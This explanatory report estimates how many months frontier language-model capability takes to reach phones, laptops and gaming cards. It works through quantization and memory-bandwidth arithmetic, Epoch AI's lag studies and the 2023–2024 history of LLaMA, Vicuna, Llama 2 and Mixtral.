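# How long frontier AI capability takes to reach consumer hardware

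## What does it take to run a language model on your own machine?

A large language model is a program that continues text. The most capable ones at any given time, called frontier models, run in data centres, and people use them over the internet. Some months or years after a frontier model first reaches a certain score on a test, a model small enough to run on a graphics card, a laptop or a phone reaches it too. This delay, called the lag, depends on how fast small models improve and on the hardware people own. The hardware limits are mainly how much memory the machine has and how fast the chip can read it.

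A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Software splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Qwen3.8 27B, for example, is a 2026 model with 27 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Qwen, Alibaba's model team, it has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens and represents each as a list of 5,120 numbers. Those numbers pass through 64 layers of calculation with the parameters, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

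Qwen3.8 27B is an open-weight model: Alibaba publishes its parameters as a file that anyone can download and run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their flagship models private and generally don't disclose how many parameters they have, but the largest open models give some idea of the scale. Alibaba's biggest has 2.4 trillion parameters. *Qwen3.8*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that compresses models for home use, lists its size as 4.9 terabytes at full precision. *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (Potanin, 2026) describes running several large open models on Nvidia's GH200, a server chip with 96 GB of fast memory. Holding the 2.4-trillion-parameter model at full precision would take 51 of these chips. Unsloth's most extreme compression, at roughly one bit per parameter, reduces the model to 397 GB.

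### Memory

The parameters have to fit in the machine's memory, with room to spare. On a desktop PC the memory that counts is the graphics card's own. On recent Apple laptops the processor and the graphics chip share a single pool. The size of the model follows from a simple formula:

size in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish a model's parameters as 16-bit numbers, so a 27-billion-parameter model takes 27 × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB of memory, which is more than any gaming graphics card has.

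Quantization shrinks the model by storing each parameter in fewer bits. The simplest 4-bit scheme in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, divides the parameters into blocks of 32, stores one 16-bit scale for each block, and rounds each parameter to one of 16 steps on that scale. The rounding reduces quality somewhat, though usually not much at 4 bits. By the formula, the 4-bit model needs 27 × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 GB.

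Real files are larger than that. bartowski, in *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF*, a widely downloaded set of compressed versions, lists the 16-bit file at 54.66 GB and the recommended 4-bit file at 17.77 GB. Several things account for the extra 4 GB or so:

- The scales take space. A block of 32 parameters needs 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, which is 4.5 bits per parameter rather than 4.
- "27B" is a rounded number. The 16-bit file implies about 27.3 billion parameters, including some extra layers for predicting several tokens at once. At 4.5 bits each, that makes 15.4 GB.
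- A "4-bit" file isn't 4 bits throughout. Rounding does more damage in some parts of the model than in others, and the usual recipe keeps the sensitive parts at 6 bits or more. The tables that turn tokens into numbers and back hold about 1.3 billion parameters each, and a version that stores both at 8 bits comes to 18.72 GB.

The 17.77 GB file uses an average of 5.2 bits per parameter, or 0.65 GB per billion parameters. This is a better rule of thumb than the formula's 0.5 GB, but it is still approximate because files with the same label can differ in size. *Qwen3.8 27B MagicQuant GGUF*, another compressed version of the same model, uses the same 4-bit label for a 15.7 GB file.

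The machine also needs working memory, and this part grows with the length of the text. For every token so far, each attention layer (a layer that looks back over the earlier text) keeps two lists of numbers, a key and a value, to avoid recomputing them at every step. Programmers call this store the KV cache. In Qwen3.8 27B only 16 of the 64 layers keep a growing store of this kind, while the other 48 carry a summary of fixed size. Each of the 16 has four key-value heads of 256 numbers, so at 16 bits (2 bytes) per number one token costs

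2 × 16 layers × 4 heads × 256 numbers × 2 bytes = 65,536 bytes

or about 64 KB. That sounds trivial, but the model accepts up to 262,144 tokens, very roughly 200,000 English words, and at that length the cache takes 17 GB, about as much as the compressed model itself. Had all 64 layers worked the same way it would take 69 GB.

A model whose file fits on a card may still not be useful there. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* reports that the 4-bit file loaded on the 24 GB RTX 3090 and RTX 4090, but could handle only about 112,000 tokens, even with the cache cut to 8 bits per number and nothing else running on the card. On the 32 GB RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, vLLM and SGLang, two programs built mainly for data centres, had room for only about 32,000 and 38,000 tokens respectively. With llama.cpp the full context length fitted, but the first word of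 an answer took roughly 30 minutes to appear, a delay the testers attributed to a software fault rather than to the card.

### Bandwidth

Memory capacity determines whether a machine can run a model. The speed at which the model generates text depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second the chip can fetch from memory.

In a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, the chip has to read the entire model to produce a single token, and then read it all again for the next. The calculation itself is cheap by comparison. Each parameter needs about one multiplication and one addition, so a token from a 27-billion-parameter model takes some 54 billion operations. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page advertises 3,352 trillion low-precision operations per second. That is a peak figure which no real program sustains, but taken at face value it would allow 62,000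 tokens per second. Memory can't deliver anything close to that. The ceiling is roughly

tokens per second = bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The RTX 5090 reads its memory at 1,792 GB per second, according to TechPowerUp. Dividing that by the 17.77 GB file gives a ceiling of about 101 tokens per second. The fastest MacBook Pro reads its memory at 614 GB per second, according to Apple's *MacBook Pro Technical Specifications*, so its ceiling with the same file is about 35 tokens per second.

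Quantization therefore makes a model faster as well as smaller. A 128 GB MacBook Pro could hold the uncompressed 54.66 GB version, but would generate no more than 11 tokens per second. Speed matters more than it used to because many current models, including Qwen3.8 27B, are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. If those steps run to 10,000 tokens, the compressed version at its maximum possible speed would take under two minutes to write them on the RTX 5090 and nearly five on the laptop.

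Actual speeds fall below the ceiling, sometimes far below. Running the same model on a single RTX 5090, Tom's Hardware measured about 20 tokens per second with vLLM and almost three times that with SGLang. Those runs used a different 4-bit format, so the ceiling of 101 is only approximate for them. Such a large difference between programs is a good reason to distrust any single speed quoted for a device.

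Long texts lower the maximum speed because the chip has to read the cache along with the parameters. With 100,000 tokens of text, the RTX 5090's limit drops from 101 tokens per second to about 74. Multi-token prediction raises the limit by using extra layers in the model to predict several tokens ahead. The full model checks these predictions in one pass, so a single reading of the parameters can yield more than one token. With two RTX 5090s sharing the work, this increased vLLM's speed from 70–80 tokens per second to 100–110.

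Data centres have two advantages in reading a model's parameters that a home machine can't match. When hundreds of people use a model at once, a chip can read each parameter once and apply it to many conversations. Splitting the model across many chips also lets them read their shares at the same time. A laptop with one user has to do all the reading itself for each token of a single conversation.

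### Mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, speed depends less on total size than it does in a model that uses every parameter for each token. Most of its layers contain many separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The chip reads only the active parameters, the ones the model uses for that token. But the router's choice changes from token to token, so the machine must keep the total parameters in memory, including those of the idle experts.

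*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) follows the best open model for a 128 GB MacBook Pro from 2024 to 2026 and shows how much speed was gained by moving from dense to mixture-of-experts models. On the M4 Max generation of that laptop, which has 546 GB per second of bandwidth, a dense 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits reads about 40 GB per token and runs at 8 to 12 tokens per second. This is fairly close to the ceiling of just under 14 found by dividing bandwidth by the data read per token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token. It takes up 63 GB, more than the dense model, but runs at 40 to 60 tokens per second, while a dense model of that size could not exceed 9.

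Using only some of its parameters for each token makes this kind of model faster, but by less than the formula predicts. If gpt-oss-120B reads 5.1/117 of its file per token, about 2.7 GB, the ceiling should be near 200 tokens per second, but the measured speed is a fifth to a third of that. Reading the cache and running the router also take time, and they probably take up most of the total when there are so few parameters to read.

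Newer models have an even higher ratio of total to active parameters. Vultr, a cloud company, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Flash Next at 125 billion parameters with 6 billion active, plus another 55 billion in lookup tables and prediction layers. At exactly 4 bits per parameter, the whole model takes up 90 GB and the active part 3 GB. This design suits machines with plenty of fairly slow memory, such as high-end laptops. It helps much less on a graphics card, which has very fast memory but not much of it.

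### What each class of device can hold

Potanin ran models on a single server, a GH200 node with 96 GB of fast memory and 480 GB of slower memory, and kept the experts in the slower memory. A 3-bit version of Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese model with a trillion total and 32 billion active parameters, took 480 GB and generated 17 tokens per second. That speed implies the node was reading about 260 GB per second, less than half the rate of the best MacBook Pro. The 4-bit version takes 622 GB, more than the node's combined 576 GB, but it still ran at 7.9 tokens per second, presumably by reading part of the model from disk. These are one person's measurements from one weekend, but they fit the arithmetic.

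Prices are harder to pin down than specifications because a memory shortage pushed them up during 2026. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, but by mid-November 2026 it was selling for close to $7,000 at the lower end, according to Engadget's *Whether it's Black Friday or a CEO scandal*. In Germany, Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* listed it from €7,176 on 30 November, after a peak above €8,000. The 16 GB MacBook Pro starts at $1,999, according to Yanko Design's *Apple just launched a MacBook Pro 24-hours before its MacBook Pro event* (2026). For the 128 GB version, the option prices in Engadget's *Apple's new MacBook Pro tops out at $15K* add up to about $7,100 for the 14-inch touchscreen model with 2 TB of storage. The RTX 5090 and the 128 GB laptop therefore cost about the same, so buyers can choose between the card's greater speed and the laptop's larger memory.

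The last column of the table uses the 0.65 GB per billion parameters from the worked example. It assumes that a model can use half of a phone's memory, two thirds of a 16 GB laptop's, all but 3 GB of a graphics card's, 80% of a 128 GB laptop's and 90% of a server's. These shares are rough guesses and would be smaller for long texts. The whole phone row is an estimate for a 2025 flagship. Using fewer bits per parameter would let every machine in the table hold a larger model. Unsloth says the 27-billion-parameter model takes 11 to 13 GB in 2-bit form, which barely fits on a 16 GB laptop, with a real loss of quality.

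On the 128 GB laptop, speed limits model size more tightly than the table suggests. A dense model that filled the available memory would write at most 6 tokens per second, so the biggest models people run on such machines are mixtures of experts.

| Device class | Memory | Bandwidth | Price, November 2026 | Largest model at 4 bits (total parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (flagship) | about 12 GB | about 75 GB/s | about $1,100 (2025 launch price) | about 9 billion |
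| 16 GB laptop (MacBook Pro, M6) | 16 GB | 153 GB/s | $1,999 | about 16 billion |
| Graphics card (RTX 3090 or 4090; RTX 5090) | 24 GB; 32 GB | about 0.9–1.0 TB/s; 1.8 TB/s | 24 GB: mostly second-hand; 32 GB: close to $7,000 | about 32 billion; about 45 billion |
| 128 GB laptop (MacBook Pro, M5 Max) | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | about $7,100 | about 155 billion |
| One server (GH200 node) | 96 GB fast + 480 GB slower | about 260 GB/s in effect, with experts in the slower memory | over A$75,000 (April 2026 list price) | about 800 billion |

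## How is the lag defined and measured?

Measuring the lag requires choosing a test, a score and a class of device. If a data-centre model scores 50% on a science exam in January and a model that fits on a gaming graphics card scores 50% in September, the lag is eight months for that exam, score and card. It could easily be twice as long for another exam or for a phone.

The best-documented estimate for consumer hardware comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress. In August 2025 it put the lag for a single gaming graphics card at 6 to 12 months. Other published figures are shorter or much longer, partly because they measure different things under the same name.

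### From closed to open, and from open to small

Before a frontier ability reaches a home computer, somebody has to publish the weights of a model that has it, and somebody has to fit that ability into a model small enough for the computer.

OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, came out on 5 December 2024. About a month and a half later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes as having matched o1. But R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for even a 128 GB laptop. The first graphics-card-sized model to reach o1's score on a widely used composite index was Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, released on 29 July 2025, six months after R1. Most of the total lag of nearly eight months was therefore the wait for a smaller model. This split is rough, since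 Epoch's remark about R1 doesn't refer to that index.

Many published estimates cover only the time open-weight models of any size take to catch up, which Epoch AI has put at three to four months. The lag for consumer hardware can't be shorter than this on the same test and with the same rules, because estimates for open models of any size already include the small ones that run on consumer hardware. Sometimes the two lags are equal. When Epoch AI compared o1 with the best downloadable model of the time on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, that model was Microsoft's Phi-4, which has about 15 billion parameters and fits comfortably on a gaming card.

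### Months and points

The same comparison put o1 ahead of Phi-4 by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. These are score gaps. On a chart with dates along the bottom and scores up the side, the score gap is the vertical distance between the frontier's line and the small models' line, while the lag is the horizontal distance. Neither of the two numbers tells a reader how long Phi-4's successors would need to catch up. For that one also needs the speed at which the frontier is moving:

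lag in months ≈ score gap ÷ frontier's gain per year × 12

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on a single scale fitted to many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight model of any size was 8 points behind on average, which is about 7 months at that rate. When Epoch AI measured the gap in time directly, it got 6 months under its strictest rule, so the conversion is reasonably accurate here.

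Converting a score gap into months works only while scores rise at a steady rate. Among models without reasoning, the best score has risen by just 6 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gap would equal a lag of 16 months. Equal score gaps from different years can therefore mean very different lags.

### Looking back and looking forward

The lag can be measured by looking back from a new small model to find the age of the frontier model it has caught up with, or by looking forward from today's frontier model to estimate when something as good will run at home. These two methods can give different answers even from the same data.

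For the backward version, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a simple formula:

gap = D − T

D is the release date of the open model and T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model had scored at least as high. By this measure, the lag for Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, which scored 53 on the composite index, is six months, because OpenAI's o3-mini had scored 55 on 30 January 2025. Measuring forward from o1, which scored 52, gives the nearly eight months mentioned above. The forward lag from o3-mini could not yet be calculated as of August 2025, since no small model had reached 55.

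The backward lag is practical because it can be measured the day a small model comes out, whereas the forward lag can't be known until a small model catches up. But a short backward lag is easy to misread as closeness to the frontier. In yaroslavvb's data from June 2026, the best open model of any size, GLM-5.2, scored 51, level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at that point, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4 months don't include the time needed to make up those nine points.

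### Epoch AI's graphics card study

Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson carried out the August 2025 study for Epoch AI. They began by working out the largest model that fits on the best gaming card of each period, using a sum much like the one for Qwen3.8 27B:

memory needed = weights + KV cache + overhead

They assumed 4-bit compression at 0.54 bytes per parameter, a cache of about 6.6 GiB for 8,000 tokens, and 2 GiB for everything else. (A GiB, or gibibyte, is about 7% more than a gigabyte.) They treated the 24 GB RTX 4090 as having 22.37 GiB of memory. A 27-billion-parameter model takes 13.6 + 6.6 + 2.0 = 22.2 GiB, which just fits. On this basis, they included models of up to 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 period and up to 40 billion for the RTX 5090 period that followed.

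These limits are reasonable, though somewhat by luck. Real 4-bit files need more than 0.54 bytes per parameter (the Qwen3.8 27B file averages 0.65), which lowers the limits, but that newer model's cache takes only about half a gigabyte for 8,000 tokens, which raises them. The rule of thumb from actual files gives similar limits of about 32 and 45 billion parameters.

Long answers are a bigger problem. Epoch notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise its cache estimate to 15 GiB. The same calculation then gives limits of roughly 11 billion parameters on the RTX 4090 and 25 billion on the RTX 5090. Several of the small models that set records in 2025 were reasoning models with more than 30 billion parameters, so under Epoch's memory assumptions they would not have fitted on either card at the answer lengths they tend to produce. Designs with a smaller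 cache raise these limits considerably.

Next, the researchers picked the strongest open models under the limits and compared them with the frontier on four measures:

- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. With four options per question, guessing scores about 25%. The average lag was 7.4 months.
- MMLU-Pro has some 12,000 multiple-choice questions on 14 subjects, from law to engineering, with up to ten options each. It tests broad knowledge along with some reasoning. The average lag was 7.3 months.
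- The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a composite of several benchmarks, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It is the index used in the examples above. The average lag was 6.3 months, but the index included both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro at the time, so it isn't independent confirmation of the other two.
- LMArena is a website where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 80 points means winning about 61% of the time. The average lag was 12.4 months.

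For each measure, Epoch fitted one straight line to the record-setting frontier models and another to the record-setting small ones. The average lag is the average distance between these lines, not an average over pairs of models. A straight line would eventually pass 100% on a test that stops there, but Epoch says S-shaped curves gave very similar results.

On LMArena, the trend lines aren't parallel: small models gained 125 points a year and frontier models 80. At those rates, the backward lag shrinks by almost seven months every year, so the 12.4-month average depends heavily on which dates it includes.

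The scores also come from several sources. Most of the GPQA Diamond scores for small models come from Artificial Analysis, while those for frontier models come from Epoch's own tests. Where neither had tested a small model, Epoch used the developer's figure, which it says tends to be slightly higher. These differences could change a lag by a month or two, because some of the matches are close.

Epoch's main caveat is that small open models are more likely to be optimized for specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The results are consistent with this, since LMArena, the only one of the four benchmarks without an answer key, has by far the longest lag. They don't prove it, though, because LMArena is based on votes for the answers people prefer, and people could like a small model's answers less even if it wasn't optimized for the other benchmarks.

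### GPT-4o and o1 as worked examples

Epoch published the scores behind its lines, so readers can trace individual models. OpenAI released GPT-4o, its flagship at the time, on 13 May 2024. The table lists the first small model to equal or beat it on each measure. The last column applies Epoch's 28-billion-parameter limit for the RTX 4090, which was still the top gaming card when the first of these models appeared.

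| Measure | GPT-4o's score | First small model to reach it (up to 40 billion parameters) | Lag | Lag under the 28-billion limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 49 | QwQ-32B-Preview: 56, 28 November 2024 | 6.5 months | 7.0 months (Phi-4) |
| MMLU-Pro | 74 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B: 74, 22 January 2025 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months (the 14-billion version) |
| Artificial Analysis index | 30 | QwQ-32B-Preview: 32, 28 November 2024 | 6.5 months | 8.3 months (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B) |
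| LMArena | 1,343 | Gemma 3 27B: 1,363, 12 March 2025 | 10.0 months | 10.0 months |

A small model caught up with GPT-4o after six and a half months on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and after ten months on LMArena, which rates models by users' votes. These were different models, and neither matched GPT-4o on both measures. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, beat GPT-4o by seven points on GPQA Diamond, but its LMArena rating was only 1,169. That was 174 points below GPT-4o's rating, which means that voters would have preferred its answer to GPT-4o's about 27% of the time. Google's Gemma 3 27B matched GPT-4o on LMArena but scored only 43 on GPQA Diamond, below GPT-4o's score.

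When Epoch published, small models had not yet fully caught up with o1. On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored 75 and the best small model in the data, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, scored 74. The scores were 84 and 82 on MMLU-Pro, and 1,398 and 1,382 on LMArena. A small model had passed o1 only on the Artificial Analysis index, by 53 to 52. It is fair to say that small models had almost caught up on everything eight months after o1's release, but the published lag depends heavily on whether almost catching up counts.

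### What moves an estimate

EXAONE 4.0 scored one point below o1, which on a 198-question test is a difference of two questions, well within the range of chance. The lag for o1 was just over seven months if that counts as a match, and more than eight months and still growing if it doesn't. Some tolerance is clearly sensible, but there is no natural place to set it. With two points of tolerance, GPT-4o's lag on GPQA Diamond drops from 6.5 months to about 4, because Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 in September 2024.

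Epoch AI's 2026 study of open models of any size shows the same effect on an average lag. Epoch recalculated the ECI many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. This gave an average lag of four months. Requiring a strictly higher score gave six months. Under the 5% rule, a poorly tested model catches up more easily because its range of plausible scores is wider. Small models often have fewer published results than large ones, so a rule of this kind could make their lag look shorter than it is.

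Different tolerances also explain some disagreements about past lags. In its October 2025 study, Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V2 as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 ECI points to GPT-4's 126. In an earlier report, as TIME described it, Epoch found that Llama 3.1 405B matched the first GPT-4 after about 16 months.

Averages can also leave out capabilities that have not been matched yet. The October study measured the horizontal distance only over scores that both lines had reached. This is hard to avoid, since there is no distance to measure above the best open model's score, but it leaves out the slowest cases. In the August 2025 data, o1's score of 75 on GPQA Diamond had gone unmatched for more than eight months, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 79 for almost six. A forward-looking average that includes GPT-4o but omits these two is too low. A backward-looking measure avoids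 this problem, but it measures something different.

A test becomes less useful for measuring the lag as frontier models near its maximum score, because their scores can barely rise further and small models eventually catch up. RedMonk (2026) found that open and closed models alike now largely solve HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and do slightly better on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On HumanEval, IBM's 30-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 matches the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from two years earlier. Granite may be as good at programming as Llama, or the test may have become too easy for both, and scores this close to the maximum can't show which.

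Hard tests have the reverse problem with old models. When yaroslavvb applied the June 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis index to every model since 2023, the early ones scored close together near the bottom, in an unreliable order. He excluded one early model, Solar Mini, because it ranked above stronger open models of its time. One way to avoid both problems is to change tests as models improve. SemiAnalysis, for example, compares open and closed models in each era on the benchmarks that defined the frontier at the time.

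A model's score can also change when an index is updated. OpenAI's o3 had 144.2 ECI points in Epoch's October 2025 data and 147.3 in its May 2026 data, while GPT-5 stayed at 150. The gap between them fell from about 6 points to about 3, although neither model had changed. This makes it risky to compare the average gap of 7 points that Epoch reported in October with the 8 points it reported in May. The Artificial Analysis index has shifted further. GPT-5 scored 69 on the version Epoch used in August 2025, while the much newer Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1.

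The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) looked back from the best open model of any size on the Artificial Analysis index and found a gap shrinking towards zero by the date in the title. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average gap was almost flat at just under five months. Even within hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) placed a single open model four months behind the frontier on narrow tasks and seven months behind on longer ones.

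The lag can differ by months depending on whether it is counted from a model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025. Counting from the announcement adds almost four months to any lag for o3, which is more than half of Epoch AI's average lag on GPQA Diamond. The announcement date is better for estimating when an ability first existed, while the release date shows more accurately how long the public had to pay for access to it. Neither date accounts for models that a company keeps private, and Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimates may understate the gap.

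Finally, the device used to measure the lag changes over time. Epoch raised its limit from 28 to 40 billion parameters when the RTX 5090 arrived, and the best small models in its 2025 data, EXAONE 4.0 (32 billion) and Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 (31 billion), exceed the old limit. Under the old limit, the best GPQA Diamond score in the data would be 69 rather than 74, the best score on the Artificial Analysis index would be 49 rather than 53, and no small model would have matched o1 on any of the four measures. Some of the progress Epoch measured therefore came from a card with more memory, which cost under $2,500 when the study appeared and close to $7,000 by November 2026. The lag was longer than the headline figure for someone who kept an RTX 4090.

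## How did ChatGPT-class models reach laptops in 2023 and 2024?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company said it had fine-tuned the chatbot from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. For the next two years, people who ran language models at home compared them with ChatGPT and GPT-4.

GPT-4 was a much higher target than GPT-3.5. On the simulated bar exam in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the 10th. In a blind comparison, human raters preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70% of 5,214 prompts. OpenAI published neither model's size. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, an outside estimate that would mean a file of at least 900 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

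### LLaMA on a MacBook

At the start of 2023, people could not run even GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at home. Its weights were private, and models of this kind usually needed several data-centre chips costing over $8,000 each, according to the programmer Simon Willison in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023).

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta trained them on more text than was usual for their size so that they would perform as well as possible while needing little compute to run. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most tests.

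Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March someone posted them as a torrent on the web forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Two US senators later wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta's vetting and safeguards seemed to have been minimal (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). The licence still ruled out commercial use, but the leak let anyone with a suitable computer experiment with the model.

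A week after the leak, on 10 March, the Bulgarian developer Georgi Gerganov published the first version of llama.cpp. Its stated goal was to run LLaMA on a MacBook using 4-bit quantization, which shrank the 7-billion-parameter model to 4 GB and the 13-billion-parameter model to just under 8 GB. Willison ran the smaller model that night and the larger one the next morning, on a 64 GB MacBook Pro with an M2 chip. On 12 March a developer got the smaller model working on a much weaker machine, a Raspberry Pi with 4 GB of memory, at about 10 seconds per token. A day later another developer had it running on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. At those speeds, a 100-token paragraph would have taken about 17 minutes on the Pi and 43 minutes on the phone.

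GPT-3's level of capability had therefore taken almost three years to reach a laptop. Published scores for LLaMA and the two OpenAI models show that ChatGPT was harder to match. MMLU, the forerunner of MMLU-Pro, is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GSM8K tests school maths, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Test | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.9 | 63.4 | 70.0 | 86.4 |
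| GSM8K | 17.8 | 50.9 | 57.1 | 92.0 |
| HumanEval | 15.8 | 23.7 | 48.1 | 67.0 |

The model on Willison's laptop solved about a third as many of the maths and programming problems as GPT-3.5. LLaMA-65B was much closer on MMLU and GSM8K, and at 4 bits it needs about 42 GB, so it could also fit on his machine. Touvron and colleagues raised its MMLU score to 68.9, about a point below GPT-3.5, with a little extra training on instructions. On that test, a laptop-sized model had almost caught up with ChatGPT's underlying model within three months. On HumanEval, LLaMA-65B still solved only half as many problems as GPT-3.5.

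### Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2

LLaMA had another weakness, which these scores don't measure. It continued text rather than answering questions, so users had to phrase a request as the beginning of a document. Fine-tuning could fix this cheaply. On 13 March 2023, researchers at Stanford introduced Alpaca (Willison, 2023), a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses written by an OpenAI model.

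Vicuna followed at the end of March. University researchers made it by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. By September, a developer quoted by Willison (2023) was running a 4-bit version in 7.5 GB of memory at 20 tokens per second. He used a T4, a modest data-centre card, but many gaming cards also had enough memory to run it.

Home users could now run a model that behaved like ChatGPT, although researchers soon argued that such models had copied ChatGPT's style better than its abilities. Voters on LMArena rated Vicuna well below GPT-4. In Epoch AI's data, the August 2023 version of Vicuna 13B has a rating of 1,145 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 has 1,275, a gap at which voters would prefer Vicuna's answer about 32% of the time.

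Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, this time under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and takes about 45 GB at 4 bits, which is too much for a gaming card but fits on a 64 GB MacBook. By the end of August, according to Willison, a project called WebLLM could run it in a web browser.

Estimates of how close Llama 2 came to GPT-3.5 vary. Meta reported that its 70-billion-parameter model scored 68.9 on MMLU and 56.8 on GSM8K, almost level with GPT-3.5, but only 29.9 on HumanEval. SemiAnalysis later combined GSM8K, HumanEval, the general-knowledge quiz TriviaQA and the harder MMLU-Pro into one score, scaling each test so that the best model of the period got 100. Llama 2 70B got 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version OpenAI sold to developers, got 75.7. MMLU-Pro's difficulty probably explains some of the difference from Meta's results. OpenAI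 also updated GPT-3.5 Turbo several times, so the version SemiAnalysis tested may have been better than the original ChatGPT.

### Mistral 7B and Mixtral

In late September 2023 the French start-up Mistral AI, two of whose founders had worked on LLaMA, released Mistral 7B. The model takes less than 5 GB at 4 bits, so it ran comfortably on an ordinary 16 GB laptop. Mistral AI reported an MMLU score of 60.1, which was ten points below GPT-3.5 but above the 57.8 of LLaMA-33B, a model with more than four times as many parameters.

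Mistral 7B scored poorly on harder tests. Epoch AI lists it at 25% on MMLU-Pro and 18% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing scores about 25%. The GPQA Diamond score is below chance probably because the model often failed to give its answer in the required form. Its LMArena rating, 1,113, was lower than Vicuna 13B's.

Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral AI released in December 2023, was the first mixture-of-experts model that many people ran at home. It has about 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion for each token. At 4 bits the file takes around 30 GB, so it needed a laptop with plenty of memory or more than one gaming graphics card. On a laptop it ran much faster than Llama 2 70B, because the chip read less than a fifth as much data for each token.

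A year after ChatGPT's launch, a model that ran on an expensive laptop had caught up with GPT-3.5 on MMLU, an exam of general knowledge. Mistral AI reported a score of 70.6 for Mixtral, compared with 70.0 for GPT-3.5. Yi-34B, a Chinese model, had already passed GPT-3.5 a few weeks earlier, with a reported score of about 76. Mixtral remained behind GPT-3.5 in programming, with 40.2 on HumanEval to GPT-3.5's 48.1.

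GPT-4 was still far ahead of other companies' models at that point, including the large ones. *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* (Willison, 2024) recalls that no other company had produced a better model by the end of 2023. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first competitor to rank above the original GPT-4 on LMArena, in February 2024, 11 months after GPT-4's release. Much of the wait for a GPT-4-class model on a laptop was therefore the time other companies took to learn how to build one of any size.

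### What the models of 2023 couldn't do

In 2023, models that ran on a laptop could write a plausible email or summarise a short article. As the scores above show, they were unreliable at tasks that required several correct steps in a row, such as solving a maths problem or writing a working program.

These models also made things up. Touvron and colleagues tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and found that LLaMA-13B answered truthfully 47% of the time and LLaMA-65B 57%. Both did much better than GPT-3, which scored 28%, but neither was a safe source of facts. In March 2023, Willison warned that the model on his laptop invented things as easily as it repeated facts, and that users had no way to tell the two apart.

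Early models that ran on laptops couldn't take in long documents. The first LLaMA models accepted 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 English words, for the question and answer together, and Llama 2 doubled this. According to Willison, models in 2023 typically accepted 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, and by the end of 2024 every serious provider had models that accepted over 100,000. The short limits affected usefulness more than test scores, since most exam questions are short. A programmer who wanted help with existing code had to choose a few pages to include.

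GPT-4 could accept images as well as text, although OpenAI didn't offer image input to the public at launch. LLaMA, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Mixtral worked only with text. In September 2024, Meta and Mistral AI released vision models small enough for a laptop, with 11 and 12 billion parameters respectively.

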